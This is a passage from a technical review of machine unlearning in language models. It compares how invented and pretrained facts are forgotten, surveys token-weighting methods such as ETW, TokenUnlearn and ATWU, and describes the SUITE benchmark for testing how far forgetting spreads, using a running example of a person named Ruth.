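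The retain set may explain part of this result. It consisted of trivia questions about the real world, which could have protected knowledge of celebrities but not of the invented authors. All three methods that showed the gap used this retain set, and plain gradient ascent, which used none, showed no gap. However, NPO with a retain loss showed no gap either, so the explanation is incomplete.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared injected, invented targets with real ones in two models that answer questions about images. They paired real faces with synthetic identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, then unlearned each group under identical settings. With NPO, performance on the injected targets collapsed within the first pass over the data, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly. A method that looks fast and thorough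 on an invented benchmark may therefore need far more training to remove real knowledge, and the extra training creates more opportunity for damage.

Both comparisons use different facts for the two conditions. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) used the same facts for both. Their benchmark, DUAL, contains about 28,600 Wikidata facts that Llama-3.1-8B already knew. (An earlier version called it DUET, which is also the name of an unrelated unlearning method.) Each fact has a popularity score based on how many Wikipedia links its subject and object have. In the direct condition, they unlearned facts from the released model. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on all 28,600 facts before unlearning.

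The table gives word-overlap scores for questions about cities. Each run tried to unlearn either the least popular 5% of facts or the most popular 5%. The first number in each cell is the score on those facts, and the second is the score on 500 facts the model should keep.

| Targets and method | Direct | Fine-tuned first |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, before unlearning | 0.691 / 0.871 | 0.987 / 0.990 |
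| Rare, gradient ascent | 0.476 / 0.717 | 0.350 / 0.931 |
| Rare, gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.465 / 0.779 | 0.756 / 0.987 |
| Rare, NPO | 0.450 / 0.790 | 0.428 / 0.944 |
| Popular, before unlearning | 0.766 / 0.871 | 0.935 / 0.990 |
| Popular, gradient ascent | 0.918 / 0.864 | 0.206 / 0.733 |
| Popular, gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.908 / 0.884 | 0.220 / 0.760 |
| Popular, NPO | 0.922 / 0.888 | 0.364 / 0.849 |

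Borisiuk and colleagues report that fine-tuning first makes unlearning smoother and leaves retention 10% to 50% higher. In this table, the advantage for rare facts is between 19% and 30%. Much of it arises because the fine-tuning also covered the facts to be kept, raising their score from 0.871 to 0.990 before unlearning. Relative to each model's starting score, the advantage is only 5% to 14%. For popular facts, the model fine-tuned first retained less than the model unlearned without it, but the latter had not forgotten anything.

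The direct model's score on popular targets rose after unlearning, from 0.766 to above 0.9. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the unlearning updates acted as further training on familiar facts. That would be strange, because gradient ascent lowers the probability of the correct answer. A change in how the model phrased its answers could also raise a word-overlap score, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

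The results might support teaching a model the facts more thoroughly before removing them. Borisiuk and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the forget data first, but they never tested fine-tuning on that data alone. To do this for Ruth, a company would have to train its model on her personal data, and if the unlearning then failed, the model would have learned the facts about her more thoroughly than before.

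### How often the model has seen a fact

Popularity on Wikipedia is only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in the training data. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, controlled frequency directly by training four small models (20 million to 210 million parameters) from scratch. They generated 10,000 biographies of invented people, with randomly chosen details such as birthdays, universities and employers, and included one group's biographies ten times as often as the others. The models also trained on questions about half of the people, and from these learned to answer questions about the other half with about 80% accuracy.

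Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned one attribute at a time, such as the employer, training only on question-answer pairs. They tested the result with questions and by having the model complete a sentence from the biography. In the smallest model, gradient ascent pushed accuracy on questions about employers well below 20% for both the frequent and the infrequent group. But on biography completion, the model retained about 20 percentage points more accuracy for the frequent group, an effect of frequency that a test using only questions would have missed.

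The gap between the two tests grew with model size. Larger models lost the ability to answer the target questions but kept more of the same information in biography completion. The frequent group was harder to unlearn at every size, and SimNPO gave similar results. Refusal training hardly affected biography completion, where accuracy stayed at 98% or higher for both groups. If the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger, question-based evaluations will overstate forgetting even more.

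The second half of the study used OLMo-7B, whose pretraining corpus is public. Krishnan and colleagues collected facts about capital cities and book authors, along with a mixed set from Wikipedia, and counted how often the two names in each fact occurred within 200 tokens of each other in the corpus. They unlearned either 100 frequent or 100 infrequent facts from each collection. The typical frequent fact occurred at least 100 times as often as the typical infrequent one.

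The model forgot the infrequent facts more thoroughly than the frequent ones for the same loss of general ability. In some runs it also stopped answering questions about the frequent facts, but it could still recognise them. When the researchers showed it those questions with their answers and asked whether each pair was true or false, its score stayed above 99%.

DUAL only partly supports this. In the direct condition, only the popular facts resisted unlearning. After fine-tuning, all three methods lowered scores on the popular targets more than on the rare ones, and also did more damage to the facts to be kept. Perhaps popular facts about cities share answers such as "Paris" with many other questions, so suppressing the answer to one question also suppresses it for others.

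### Repetition, entanglement and recency

At least three things could explain why injected and pretrained knowledge behave differently. A pretrained fact has usually appeared many more times in training than an injected one. It may also share parameters with other knowledge. And the model usually learned it long before the injected facts.

The evidence for repetition is the strongest. Krishnan and colleagues trained models from scratch with frequent and infrequent biographies mixed together. Both groups had the same kinds of randomly chosen facts, so neither entanglement nor recency can easily explain the difference between them. But the extra copies used newly sampled sentence templates, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of more varied wording.

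Models seem to unlearn recently learned data more slowly, contrary to what one might expect. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* reports an experiment in which models were trained on the same four datasets in different orders. The dataset to be unlearned, a collection of refusals to unsafe questions, came first, second, third or last. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and update method, unlearning was slowest when the model had learned the refusals last. With NPO on Llama-3.1-8B, the average log-probability of refusing fell by 2.2 when the refusals came first and by only 0.7 when they came last.

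If this holds for facts, recency makes injected knowledge harder to unlearn, so it can't explain why the invented faces and landmarks were forgotten so quickly. TOFU would also be harder in one respect than a real request, because models unlearn its invented authors immediately after learning them. But refusing is a behaviour, not a fact, and all four stages were fine-tuning, so the experiment gives little evidence about facts learned early in pretraining.

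Training order also complicates the retrained reference. For a simple linear model, the same paper proves that if two models learned the same data in different orders, the difference between their parameters after t steps of gradient ascent is

$$\Delta\theta_t=(I+M)^t\,\Delta\theta_0$$

where Δθ₀ is the difference at the start, I is the identity matrix, and M depends on the forget set and the step size. Along the directions that matter for the forget set, the difference grows exponentially, so the two models can't both stay close to a single reference. Some of this growth comes from gradient ascent itself, which has no stopping point on this loss. However, the language models also diverged within a few steps, including with NPO and SimNPO. TOFU avoids most of the problem because it teaches all the authors in a single stage, whereas commercial models go through several.

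Entanglement is a popular explanation but has the least direct evidence. Chew and colleagues support it with a theoretical result. Suppose that unlearning has to lower the score on the target by γ. For injected knowledge, a company can restore the parameters from before the fine-tuning and lose nothing the model knew at that point. For pretrained knowledge, under certain assumptions, the score on other concepts must fall by at least

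$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

where μ, K and ε₀ are constants from the proof. This is above zero only if γ is greater than 2Kε₀/μ, so it guarantees a cost only when the model has enough to forget. The free option for injected knowledge isn't available in TOFU either, since restoring the old parameters would also erase the authors that the model should keep.

Chew and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate entanglement, because the real faces and landmarks had presumably also appeared far more often than the invented ones. Wu and colleagues' chunk experiments come closer to isolating it, but they show only that entanglement within a passage matters. They don't measure how entangled a pretrained fact is with the rest of the model's knowledge.

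In DUAL, fine-tuning didn't change how often the popular facts had appeared in pretraining, and it probably left most of their connections to other knowledge in place. Yet gradient ascent then lowered the model's score on these facts to 0.206, far below its 0.766 before any fine-tuning, so unlearning did more than undo the extra training. This result is hard to interpret. Either a short fine-tuning step can make well-established facts easier to remove, or it teaches the model a fixed way of answering that unlearning can easily disrupt. A test that changes the form of the question, like the one Krishnan and colleagues used, could help decide between these explanations.

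### Criticism of the benchmarks and the case for invention

In a position paper, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that current unlearning benchmarks are weak and sometimes misleading measures of progress. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate sets of questions to test forgetting and retention. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers.

Testing forgotten and retained knowledge separately can miss failures that appear when one prompt combines two TOFU questions, the first about a forgotten author and the second about a retained one. The retrained reference model got the first wrong and the second right, as it should. A model trained to refuse questions about the forgotten authors refused the whole prompt. Another method uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions, but the classifier did not flag the combined prompt, and the model answered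 both questions correctly. A model trained with gradient ascent, usually considered a weaker method, answered the retained question about as well as when it appeared alone, although its score was lower to begin with.

Thaker and colleagues also nearly solved TOFU without changing the model. Their filter searches each question and answer for the full name of a forgotten author and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with a refusal. It blocked every question about the forgotten authors in the two smaller tasks and 99.7% in the largest, without blocking anything it should have let through. It works because Maini and colleagues had told GPT-4 to include the author's full name in every question. The filter would not help Ruth if someone asked about the county chess champion who works at St Anne's without naming her. It also doesn't meet TOFU's stricter standard, since a fixed refusal doesn't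 resemble the answers of a retrained model.

These problems aren't specific to invented facts. When Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a model that had unlearned real biosecurity knowledge with RMU lost about 28% of its accuracy, while the original model generally improved. Benchmarks of real people have the further problem that, without the training data, nobody can say which neighbouring facts a perfectly unlearned model would still know. RWKU, for example, expects a model to forget a celebrity but keep neighbouring facts.

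The best reason to keep invented benchmarks is that their training data is known. Without that knowledge, researchers cannot tell over-forgetting from the correct loss of a fact that the model learned only from the forget set. TOFU also resembles some real requests better than a test on celebrities does. Maini and colleagues designed it around a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article, and they expect most deletion requests to concern people who appear rarely in the training data. The results on frequency suggest that facts about such people are easier to unlearn than facts about Stephen King.

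There is therefore little reason to expect a method that fails on TOFU to work on harder targets, but one that succeeds still needs to be tested on pretrained knowledge. Some benchmarks include both invented facts and pretrained knowledge. LUME combines invented biographies with those of real people, and PULSE tests injected and pretrained knowledge separately.

Invented facts can also be included in the training data from the start instead of being added later by fine-tuning. Krishnan and colleagues did this with their biographies, which let them set the frequency of every fact and still know exactly where the model had learned it. Doing the same in a large model would mean adding invented people to a real pretraining corpus, at frequencies ranging from one document to thousands. The main obstacle is the cost of the second pretraining run needed for the retrained reference.

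## Choosing which tokens and spans to unlearn

A forget set determines which texts the model trains against, but not which words within them. Suppose the company has one sentence about Ruth, and she wants the model to forget only her employer:

> Ruth won the county chess title and works as a nurse at **St Anne's**.

The example treats each word as one token. The words in bold are *forget-specific tokens*, which carry the information to be removed. Words such as "the", "as" and "at" are *structural tokens*, ordinary language that the model should keep. "Chess" and "nurse" fit neither group well, because they carry information about Ruth that she did not ask the company to remove.

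If the forget loss covers the whole sentence, gradient ascent makes the hospital less likely after Ruth's name, but it also makes "at" less likely after "nurse". Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, describe a passage in which Harry says "My name is Harry". Training against the last word mostly teaches the model that a name does not follow "my name is". Gradient ascent also pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability, so the damage can start with the wrong words. If the model gives "Anne's" a probability of 0.97 and "works" a probability of 0.30, gradient ascent at first pushes more than 20 times as hard on "works". *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes catastrophic forgetting to penalizing all tokens alike.

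Token-weighted unlearning gives each forget token its own weight z:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,z)=\sum_{x\in D_r}\sum_{t}\ell_r(x_t\mid x_{<t};\theta)\;+\;\sum_{x\in D_f}\sum_{t} z_{x,t}\,\ell_f(x_t\mid x_{<t};\theta)$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives the usual objective. The ideal weights for Ruth's sentence are 1 for "St" and "Anne's" and 0 for everything else. The methods below differ mainly in how they estimate these weights.

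### Comparing two models

Eldan and Russinovich estimated what a model that had never read the Harry Potter novels would predict for each token in them. They made this estimate in two ways and combined the results.

One way is to train a copy of the model further on the novels. If this "reinforced" copy gives a token a higher score than the original model does, the token probably depends on the novels, so the method lowers its score:

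$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Each v holds a score for every possible next token, and ReLU replaces negative differences with zero. Suppose the original model scores "Ron" at 10 and "Sarah" at 6, and the reinforced copy scores them at 13 and 5. With α = 2, "Ron" drops to 4 and "Sarah" stays at 6, so "Sarah" now scores higher. The correction does little when the original model already gives "Ron" a probability near 1, because further training barely raises its score.

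The other way uses a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, which GPT-4 listed with generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". Eldan and Russinovich substituted the replacements into the text, recorded the original model's predictions, and trained the model to make the same predictions on the unaltered text. For Ruth, a company would record what the model predicts after "Jane works as a nurse at" and train it to predict the same after "Ruth works as a nurse at". The aim is to break the link between Ruth and the hospital without erasing either name. Structural tokens need no special treatment, since the model predicts "as" after "works" in both versions.

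Replacing names can make a passage inconsistent, as when Harry introduces himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich therefore left repeated names out of the loss and lowered the scores of replacements for names that had already appeared.

After 120 training steps on Llama-2-7B, the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero, and that of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. Scores on seven general benchmarks fell by at most 2.3 percentage points. However, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) argues that removing Harry Potter is harder than reported, and in the MUSE tests a model unlearned with this method kept most of its factual score on the books. GPT-4 may also have built the dictionary using its own knowledge of the novels, which it would not have for Ruth.

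Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, turned the comparison into a rule for selecting tokens. They train one assistant model on all the data and another on the retain set alone, then select a token if

$$\big|\,p_{\text{full}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-p_{\text{retain}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,\big|>\gamma$$

They apply the forget loss to a window of five tokens around each selected one to remove the whole phrase. This brings some structural tokens back into the loss. For example, selecting "St" would also include "nurse" and "at".

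Token selection helped only slightly on news articles. With gradient ascent and a retain loss, it raised the retained-knowledge score from 0.17 to 0.20, but the score was 0.55 before unlearning. On TOFU, the truth score on the retained authors was 0.44 to 0.48 with selection and 0.39 without it. However, NPO with a retain loss also reached 0.48 without selection.

The rule also requires an assistant that has never seen the forget data. On TOFU, such a neural assistant is close to a retrained reference, and a company that could train one for its own model would have little need to unlearn. Wan and colleagues also tried n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it and need only about 20 megabytes of memory. These worked about as well as fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter models, but on TOFU they used only the two preceding words. If the retain set contained other articles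 about the hospital, both assistants would predict "Anne's" after "at St", and the rule would skip it.

### Asking a language model to label the words

In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4 divide the words in each forget text into unwanted and general ones. As an alternative, they used DistilBERT, a small model that predicts missing words. They hid one word at a time and counted it as general if DistilBERT could predict it from the rest of the text.

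One advantage of an annotator like ChatGPT is that a company can give it Ruth's letter, so it could mark the hospital and leave the chess title alone. But unless the company ran the annotator itself, it would be sending personal data to another firm. Some texts are also too long for ChatGPT to take at once. The book samples in MUSE contain about 175,000 words each, so Zhou and colleagues used DistilBERT for them. A company could split a book into passages, but an annotator given only one passage might miss what mattered to the plot.

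Good labels alone did not prevent damage. When Zhou and colleagues unlearned ten TOFU authors with NPO, the model's utility score fell from 0.76 to 0.11, a drop of about 86%. When they used ChatGPT's labels to exclude general words from the forget loss, the score still fell by 74%, and the model still became worse at predicting those words.

They therefore added a loss that trains the model to keep predicting the general words in each forget text. They also replaced NPO's forget loss with one that directly lowers the raw score of each unwanted word, because training can otherwise reduce a word's probability by raising the scores of all the others. With both changes and ChatGPT's labels, the model kept about 70% utility after unlearning 20 authors. The method did less well on the Harry Potter books with DistilBERT's labels. With a retain loss, it scored 40.2 on retained knowledge, while SimNPO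 without any labels scored 52.7 and removed slightly more of the target facts.

### Using the model's uncertainty

Using the model's own predictions to choose tokens takes less work. *SHRED* (2026) treats the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability as the information to forget, on the grounds that general knowledge of the language is enough to predict punctuation and stock phrases but not unusual names or dates.

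Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Their method is called ETW (entropy-guided token weighting). For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary V, the weights are

$$H_t=-\sum_{v\in V}p(v\mid x_{<t})\log p(v\mid x_{<t}),\qquad z_t=\frac{n\,H_t}{\sum_{j}H_j}$$

The weights average 1, so some are above 1. Entropy can separate tokens that have the same probability. Suppose two correct tokens each have a probability of 0.6. For the first, a single alternative has the remaining 0.4, and the entropy is 0.67. For the second, 40 alternatives share the remaining 0.4 equally, and the entropy is 2.15, which suggests a choice among many names or occupations.

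ETW did well on small models. When Koh and colleagues used it to unlearn 20 TOFU authors from a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the average probability of the informative tokens fell from 0.957 to 0.415, the same as in a retrained model. Plain gradient ascent left it at 0.578. ETW also passed TOFU's forget quality test on the models with one and three billion parameters, but failed it on Llama-2-7B. NPO passed on all three without token weights, but reduced utility somewhat more than ETW did.

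ETW reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 53.0% to 36.5%, while unweighted gradient ascent reduced it to 39.8%. A simple rule that selects named entities did equally well. For this comparison, Koh and colleagues chose runs with similar general ability, all of which had lost about ten percentage points on MMLU.

The main weakness is that a thoroughly memorised secret has low entropy. If the model assigns a very high probability to St Anne's as Ruth's workplace, the method gives the hospital's name little weight. High entropy can also reflect ordinary variation in wording rather than information. Koh and colleagues show that the method highlights the beginnings of "Waiter" and "Optometrist" in an answer about the jobs of an author's parents. A later analysis of this kind of answer found that the method also gives weight to "respectable", "both" and "had".

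### Masking the subject

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, look for tokens whose probability depends on the subject of the question. Their method, TokenUnlearn, hides the nouns in the question and measures how far the log-probability of each answer token changes:

$$\Delta_t=\big|\log p(x_t\mid\text{original})-\log p(x_t\mid\text{masked})\big|$$

Suppose hiding "Ruth" in a question about her job lowers the probability of "Anne's" from 0.97 to 0.05 and that of "at" from 0.95 to 0.90. The log probabilities fall by 2.97 and 0.05, so the method selects "Anne's", part of the hospital's name, even though the model had given it a high probability. TokenUnlearn rescales these changes and combines them with entropy, weighting the changes 0.7 and entropy 0.3. It then applies the forget loss to the highest-scoring 20% of tokens in each example.

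On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, this selection raised gradient ascent's score on retained answers from 0.42 to 0.63 and cut its score on forgotten answers from 0.16 to 0.07. The gains were smaller on hazardous knowledge. With NPO, the selection lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 34.7% to 32.8% and raised MMLU from 54.8% to 56.9%.

Wu and Zhou acknowledge that the scores are less precise when a text expresses a fact through pronouns or implicit references. The scores may also be misleading when an answer repeats part of the question. If the answer begins "Ruth works at", hiding "Ruth" in the question makes the repeated name much less likely, so the name can get a high score although it reveals nothing new. The fixed share is also crude, because the method would select a fifth of the tokens in a long article even if it contained only one secret.

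### ATWU and retain conflict

*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) derives the token weights from the unlearning objective. Its method, ATWU (alternating token-weighted unlearning), needs a retain set but no labels or assistant models. It relies on the idea that a model can stop predicting "Anne's" after Ruth's name without getting worse on the retain set, but would get worse at ordinary English if it stopped predicting "at".

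Let R(θ) be the total loss on the retain set and R\* its lowest possible value. For a set A of forget tokens, the *retain conflict* is

$$\kappa(A)=\min_{\theta}\Big[R(\theta)-R^{*}+\sum_{i\in A}\big(\ell_f^{\,i}(\theta)-\ell_f^{\min}\big)\Big]$$

The sum measures how far the tokens in A are from being fully forgotten, since ℓ_f^min is the lowest value the forget loss can take. If κ(A) is near zero, some setting of the parameters forgets every token in A and still does almost as well as possible on the retain set.

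The method's theory assumes a clean gap between the two kinds of token. For some ε ≥ 0 and δ > 0, all the forget-specific tokens F\* together have low conflict, and every structural token has high conflict by itself:

$$\kappa(F^{*})\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa(\{i\})\ge\varepsilon+\delta\ \text{ for every structural token } i$$

Computing κ would require a separate optimisation for each token. Yüce and colleagues instead minimise the token-weighted loss jointly over the parameters and the choice of tokens, with the number of selected tokens fixed. Their recovery theorem states that, under the separation assumption, the best solution selects no structural tokens as long as this number does not exceed the true number of forget-specific tokens. If the two numbers are equal, the solution selects exactly the forget-specific tokens.

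The proof compares the conflict of different selections. Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.4. A selection of only forget-specific tokens has a conflict of at most 0.1, while any selection containing a structural token has a conflict of at least 0.5, so the best selection contains no structural tokens.

The theorem requires a good estimate of how many tokens to select, and it requires training to reach the global minimum, which is not guaranteed for neural networks. It also defines forget-specific tokens by their low conflict. Whether those are the tokens Ruth wants removed depends on the retain set.

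In practice, ATWU computes each weight from the model's internal activations h at that token:

$$z_{x,t}=\sigma\big(\langle w,\,h_\theta(x_t)\rangle\big)$$

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The scorer learns only the vector w, which starts at zero and so gives every token a weight of one half. Two penalties then push each weight towards 0 or 1 and keep the average weight near a chosen share.

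Training alternates between several steps that update the model with the scorer fixed and one step that updates the scorer with the model fixed. In one experiment, updating the scorer after every five model steps reduced the target score by 70.5%, while updating it after every step reduced it by only 31.3%. A scorer trained only on the original model reduced it by 35.0%. Yüce and colleagues explain that the original model predicts memorised text almost perfectly, so the scorer gets little signal about which tokens matter until unlearning has begun.

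### Results on TOFU and RWKU

Yüce and colleagues measured forgetting with a worst-case paraphrase test like that of Singh and colleagues, and used a language model judge to score it. Each table cell gives the percentage drop in the target score, then the percentage drop in the retained score. The TOFU task was to unlearn 20 invented authors from Llama-3.1-8B, and the RWKU task was to unlearn 10 real people from Phi-3 Mini.

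| Method | TOFU: target / retained | RWKU: target / retained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 39.7 / 17.3 | 81.9 / 36.7 |
| NPO | 48.0 / 5.0 | 47.6 / 39.1 |
| SimNPO | 69.3 / 6.5 | 51.8 / 29.7 |
| RMU | 87.2 / 1.3 | – |
| JensUn | 98.0 / 9.6 | 85.4 / 36.1 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 66.8 / 4.8 | 78.0 / 26.1 |
| ATWU | 95.2 / 3.5 | 81.4 / 22.7 |

Weighted gradient ascent multiplies the loss on each token by a power of the token's probability, so the weight shrinks as the token becomes less likely. ATWU has the largest difference between the two falls on both benchmarks. JensUn removed more, but on TOFU its output became so repetitive that a judge preferred it to the original model's only 11% of the time. After careful tuning, RMU came close to ATWU without weighting tokens. Each figure comes from a single run.

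RWKU is the harder benchmark because the forget data are paragraphs but the test items are questions. Even ATWU lost more than a fifth of the retained score on RWKU.

ATWU also needs enough forget data to train its scorer. When the target was only two TOFU authors, the difference between the two falls on a one-billion-parameter model was 72.2 percentage points for DPO and 29.5 for ATWU. Ruth's forget set might be even smaller.

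### What perfect labels would add

To check the weights directly, Yüce and colleagues compared them with labels that Zhou and colleagues had released for TOFU. They measured agreement with AUROC, the probability that a random forget-specific token scores higher than a random structural one. Random guessing would score 50%. ATWU averaged 75%, entropy and noun selection 67% to 68%, and the two-model comparisons between 54% and 63%. Weighting by confidence alone scored 33%, so it usually ranked structural tokens higher. Koh and colleagues report better agreement for entropy, but they credit their labels to a different source, so the figures may not be comparable.

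The labels can also be used to estimate how much any selection method could achieve. The next table shows the difference between the two falls, in percentage points, after unlearning 20 authors from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The saturated loss is the one that weighted gradient ascent uses. The last column uses ATWU's version of this loss, which also puts the token's weight in the exponent.

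| Token weights | Gradient ascent | Saturated loss | ATWU's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 24.8 | 41.5 | – |
| Learned by ATWU | 27.2 | 58.5 | 78.1 |
| Labels | 39.5 | 86.2 | 86.2 |

With the saturated loss, the labels add 44.7 points over equal weights. If the labels are correct, this is roughly the most that any way of selecting tokens could add to that loss on this task. ATWU's learned weights add 17.0 points with the same loss, and its modified loss adds another 19.6, so more than half of its total gain comes from how it uses the weights. Better selection is of limited use with a poor loss, since plain gradient ascent with the labels still scores slightly below the saturated loss with equal weights.

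### Where the methods disagree about Ruth's sentence

The invented numbers below show how the methods could give different results. The second column of figures comes from a model trained without any text about Ruth. The entropy weights cover only these five words.

| Word | Probability, current model | Probability, model without Ruth | Entropy | Entropy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chess | 0.70 | 0.02 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
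| nurse | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| at | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| St | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Anne's | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the two-model comparison selects every word except "at". Weighting by entropy gives the most weight to "chess" and equal weight to "Anne's" and "at". Weighting by confidence gives more weight to "Anne's" and "at" than to "chess". Masking Ruth's name would probably give high scores to the same four words that the two-model comparison selects, because all four depend on who the sentence is about.

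An annotator can learn from Ruth's letter that she objects only to the mention of her employer, but none of these methods can detect this. ATWU can take her wishes into account only through the retain set. If that set includes a text about Ruth's chess title, suppressing "chess" conflicts with retaining that text. If the set contains nothing about her, suppressing "chess" barely affects performance on it, and the word counts as forget-specific. The experiments on TOFU and RWKU do not test this difference, because the goal in both benchmarks is to forget everything about a person.

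### When the information isn't in separate tokens

All these methods assume that a few tokens contain the information. That assumption suits TOFU, where a typical answer is a stock sentence with a name or an occupation in it. It is also consistent with the earlier finding that training on only the important biosecurity words worked about as well as training on the full text.

Some secrets consist entirely of common words. In "Ruth did not train as a nurse", the damaging word is "not". A method that selects nouns would choose "nurse", and entropy would give "not" little weight if the model assigned it a high probability after "did". Retain conflict can handle this case in principle because it applies to a word in its context. Unlearning could make "not" less likely after "Ruth did" and leave its probability unchanged elsewhere. But the model might then complete the sentence as "Ruth did train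 as a nurse", which replaces the secret with a falsehood.

Readers can infer other secrets only by combining several sentences. Suppose an article mentions in one paragraph that Ruth misses work every third Monday, and in another that the local clinic gives chemotherapy on those days. No token states her illness, so no choice of token weights can single it out. As in deep unlearning, the company would have to remove one of the two supporting facts. The plot of a novel or the argument of a textbook can be spread across many pages in the same way.

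Results on longer texts are less encouraging than those on TOFU. In Wan and colleagues' test on news articles, selecting tokens hardly improved retention. When Zhou and colleagues used their method with a retain loss, also on news articles, the factual score on the forget set fell only from 63.7 to 54.7. Wu and colleagues did not weight tokens in their experiments on running prose, so it is unknown whether good weights would have protected the retained facts.

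Separate tokens may also share parameters. Wu and Zhou prove that selecting tokens can improve the ratio of useful to harmful gradient by a factor of about T/K, where T is the number of tokens in a text and K is the number that carry the target. For Ruth's 14-word sentence, that would be a factor of seven. The proof assumes that, on average, gradients on forget-specific tokens are at right angles to those on other tokens. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with NPO, general words became harder to predict even when they were excluded from the loss, which counts against this assumption.

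The overlap between the two kinds of knowledge also depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and the three unlearning algorithms fixed. With each algorithm, models that stored knowledge in a less entangled way forgot the target with less damage to their other knowledge. The same sentence with the same token weights may therefore be harder to unlearn from one model than from another.

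## How far forgetting spreads beyond the forget set

Suppose the company trains the model not to answer a single question, "Where does Ruth work?" It wants the model to also fail on "Which nurse works at St Anne's?" but still answer "Where does Paul work?" *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* describes these two requirements as asymmetric, because the model has to fail on every wording of a few facts while retaining everything else it knows, which nobody can list in full.

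### The Challenger disaster as a test

The paper's dataset, SUITE, tests both requirements. One of its topics is the Challenger disaster of January 1986, when a US space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The researchers chose 25 facts about it and wrote three questions for each:

- A *direct* question names the topic and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart.
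- A *reverse* question gives the fact and asks for the topic, such as which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds.
- An *indirect* question leaves out the name and relies on other clues, such as how far into the flight the disaster of January 1986 happened.

Each question has 15 variants: ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of the variants reveals it. The training data contains direct and reverse questions, while indirect questions appear only in the test.

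The retain questions cover 16 tiers of closeness to the topic. The nearest tier concerns the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight, and later tiers move out to other shuttles, accidents and space missions. Two more groups resemble the forget questions only superficially. One copies their sentence structure, such as asking how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. The other reuses their words, such as asking the depth of Challenger Deep, a part of the Pacific Ocean floor. There are also general knowledge questions.

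To test how much the extra detail helps, the researchers built a smaller training set based on Singh and colleagues' older design, with only direct forget questions and retain questions on related topics. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B, with the smaller set first and SUITE second. The last column shows the percentage of retain questions answered correctly. The other columns show the percentage of the 25 facts that the model still revealed, so one fact is 4%.

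| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any question | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 51.1 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0 / 4 | 12 / 4 | 8 / 0 | 16 / 4 | 23.8 / 45.2 |
| NPO | 16 / 8 | 28 / 12 | 92 / 0 | 96 / 12 | 40.8 / 39.8 |
| RMU | 4 / 8 | 80 / 68 | 100 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 46.9 / 49.8 |
| JensUn | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 12 / 0 | 12 / 0 | 45.7 / 49.1 |

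After NPO training on the older set, direct questions revealed only four of the 25 facts, but 24 were revealed by at least one kind of question. Training on SUITE cut that number to three. Most of that gain comes from the reverse questions, which SUITE includes in training. The indirect questions are a fairer test of spread because neither training set contains them, and the improvement on those was smaller, from 28% to 12%. The paper reports that SUITE improved both forgetting and retention for every method except RMU, but NPO's retention fell by one percentage point.

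RMU did well on direct questions but failed on almost everything else. After training on the older set, the RMU model broke down on every capitalised "Challenger" but not on the lower-case "challenger". Reverse and indirect questions don't contain the name. RMU therefore seems to have disrupted the model's response to a word without removing the facts about the accident.

### How the retain set helps define the target

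Many different changes to the model can make both the forget loss and the retain loss low, and most of them are wrong. The older training set leaves at least four of them open:

| What the model might learn | Unwanted result | Data that discourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Fail whenever "Challenger" appears | It loses the depth of Challenger Deep | Retain questions with the same words |
| Fail on "How many seconds after…" | It loses Usain Bolt's time | Retain questions with the same form |
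| Fail on anything about the shuttle | It loses the year of the first flight | Retain questions from the nearest tier |
| Fail only when the question names the topic | It still answers reverse questions | Reverse forget questions |

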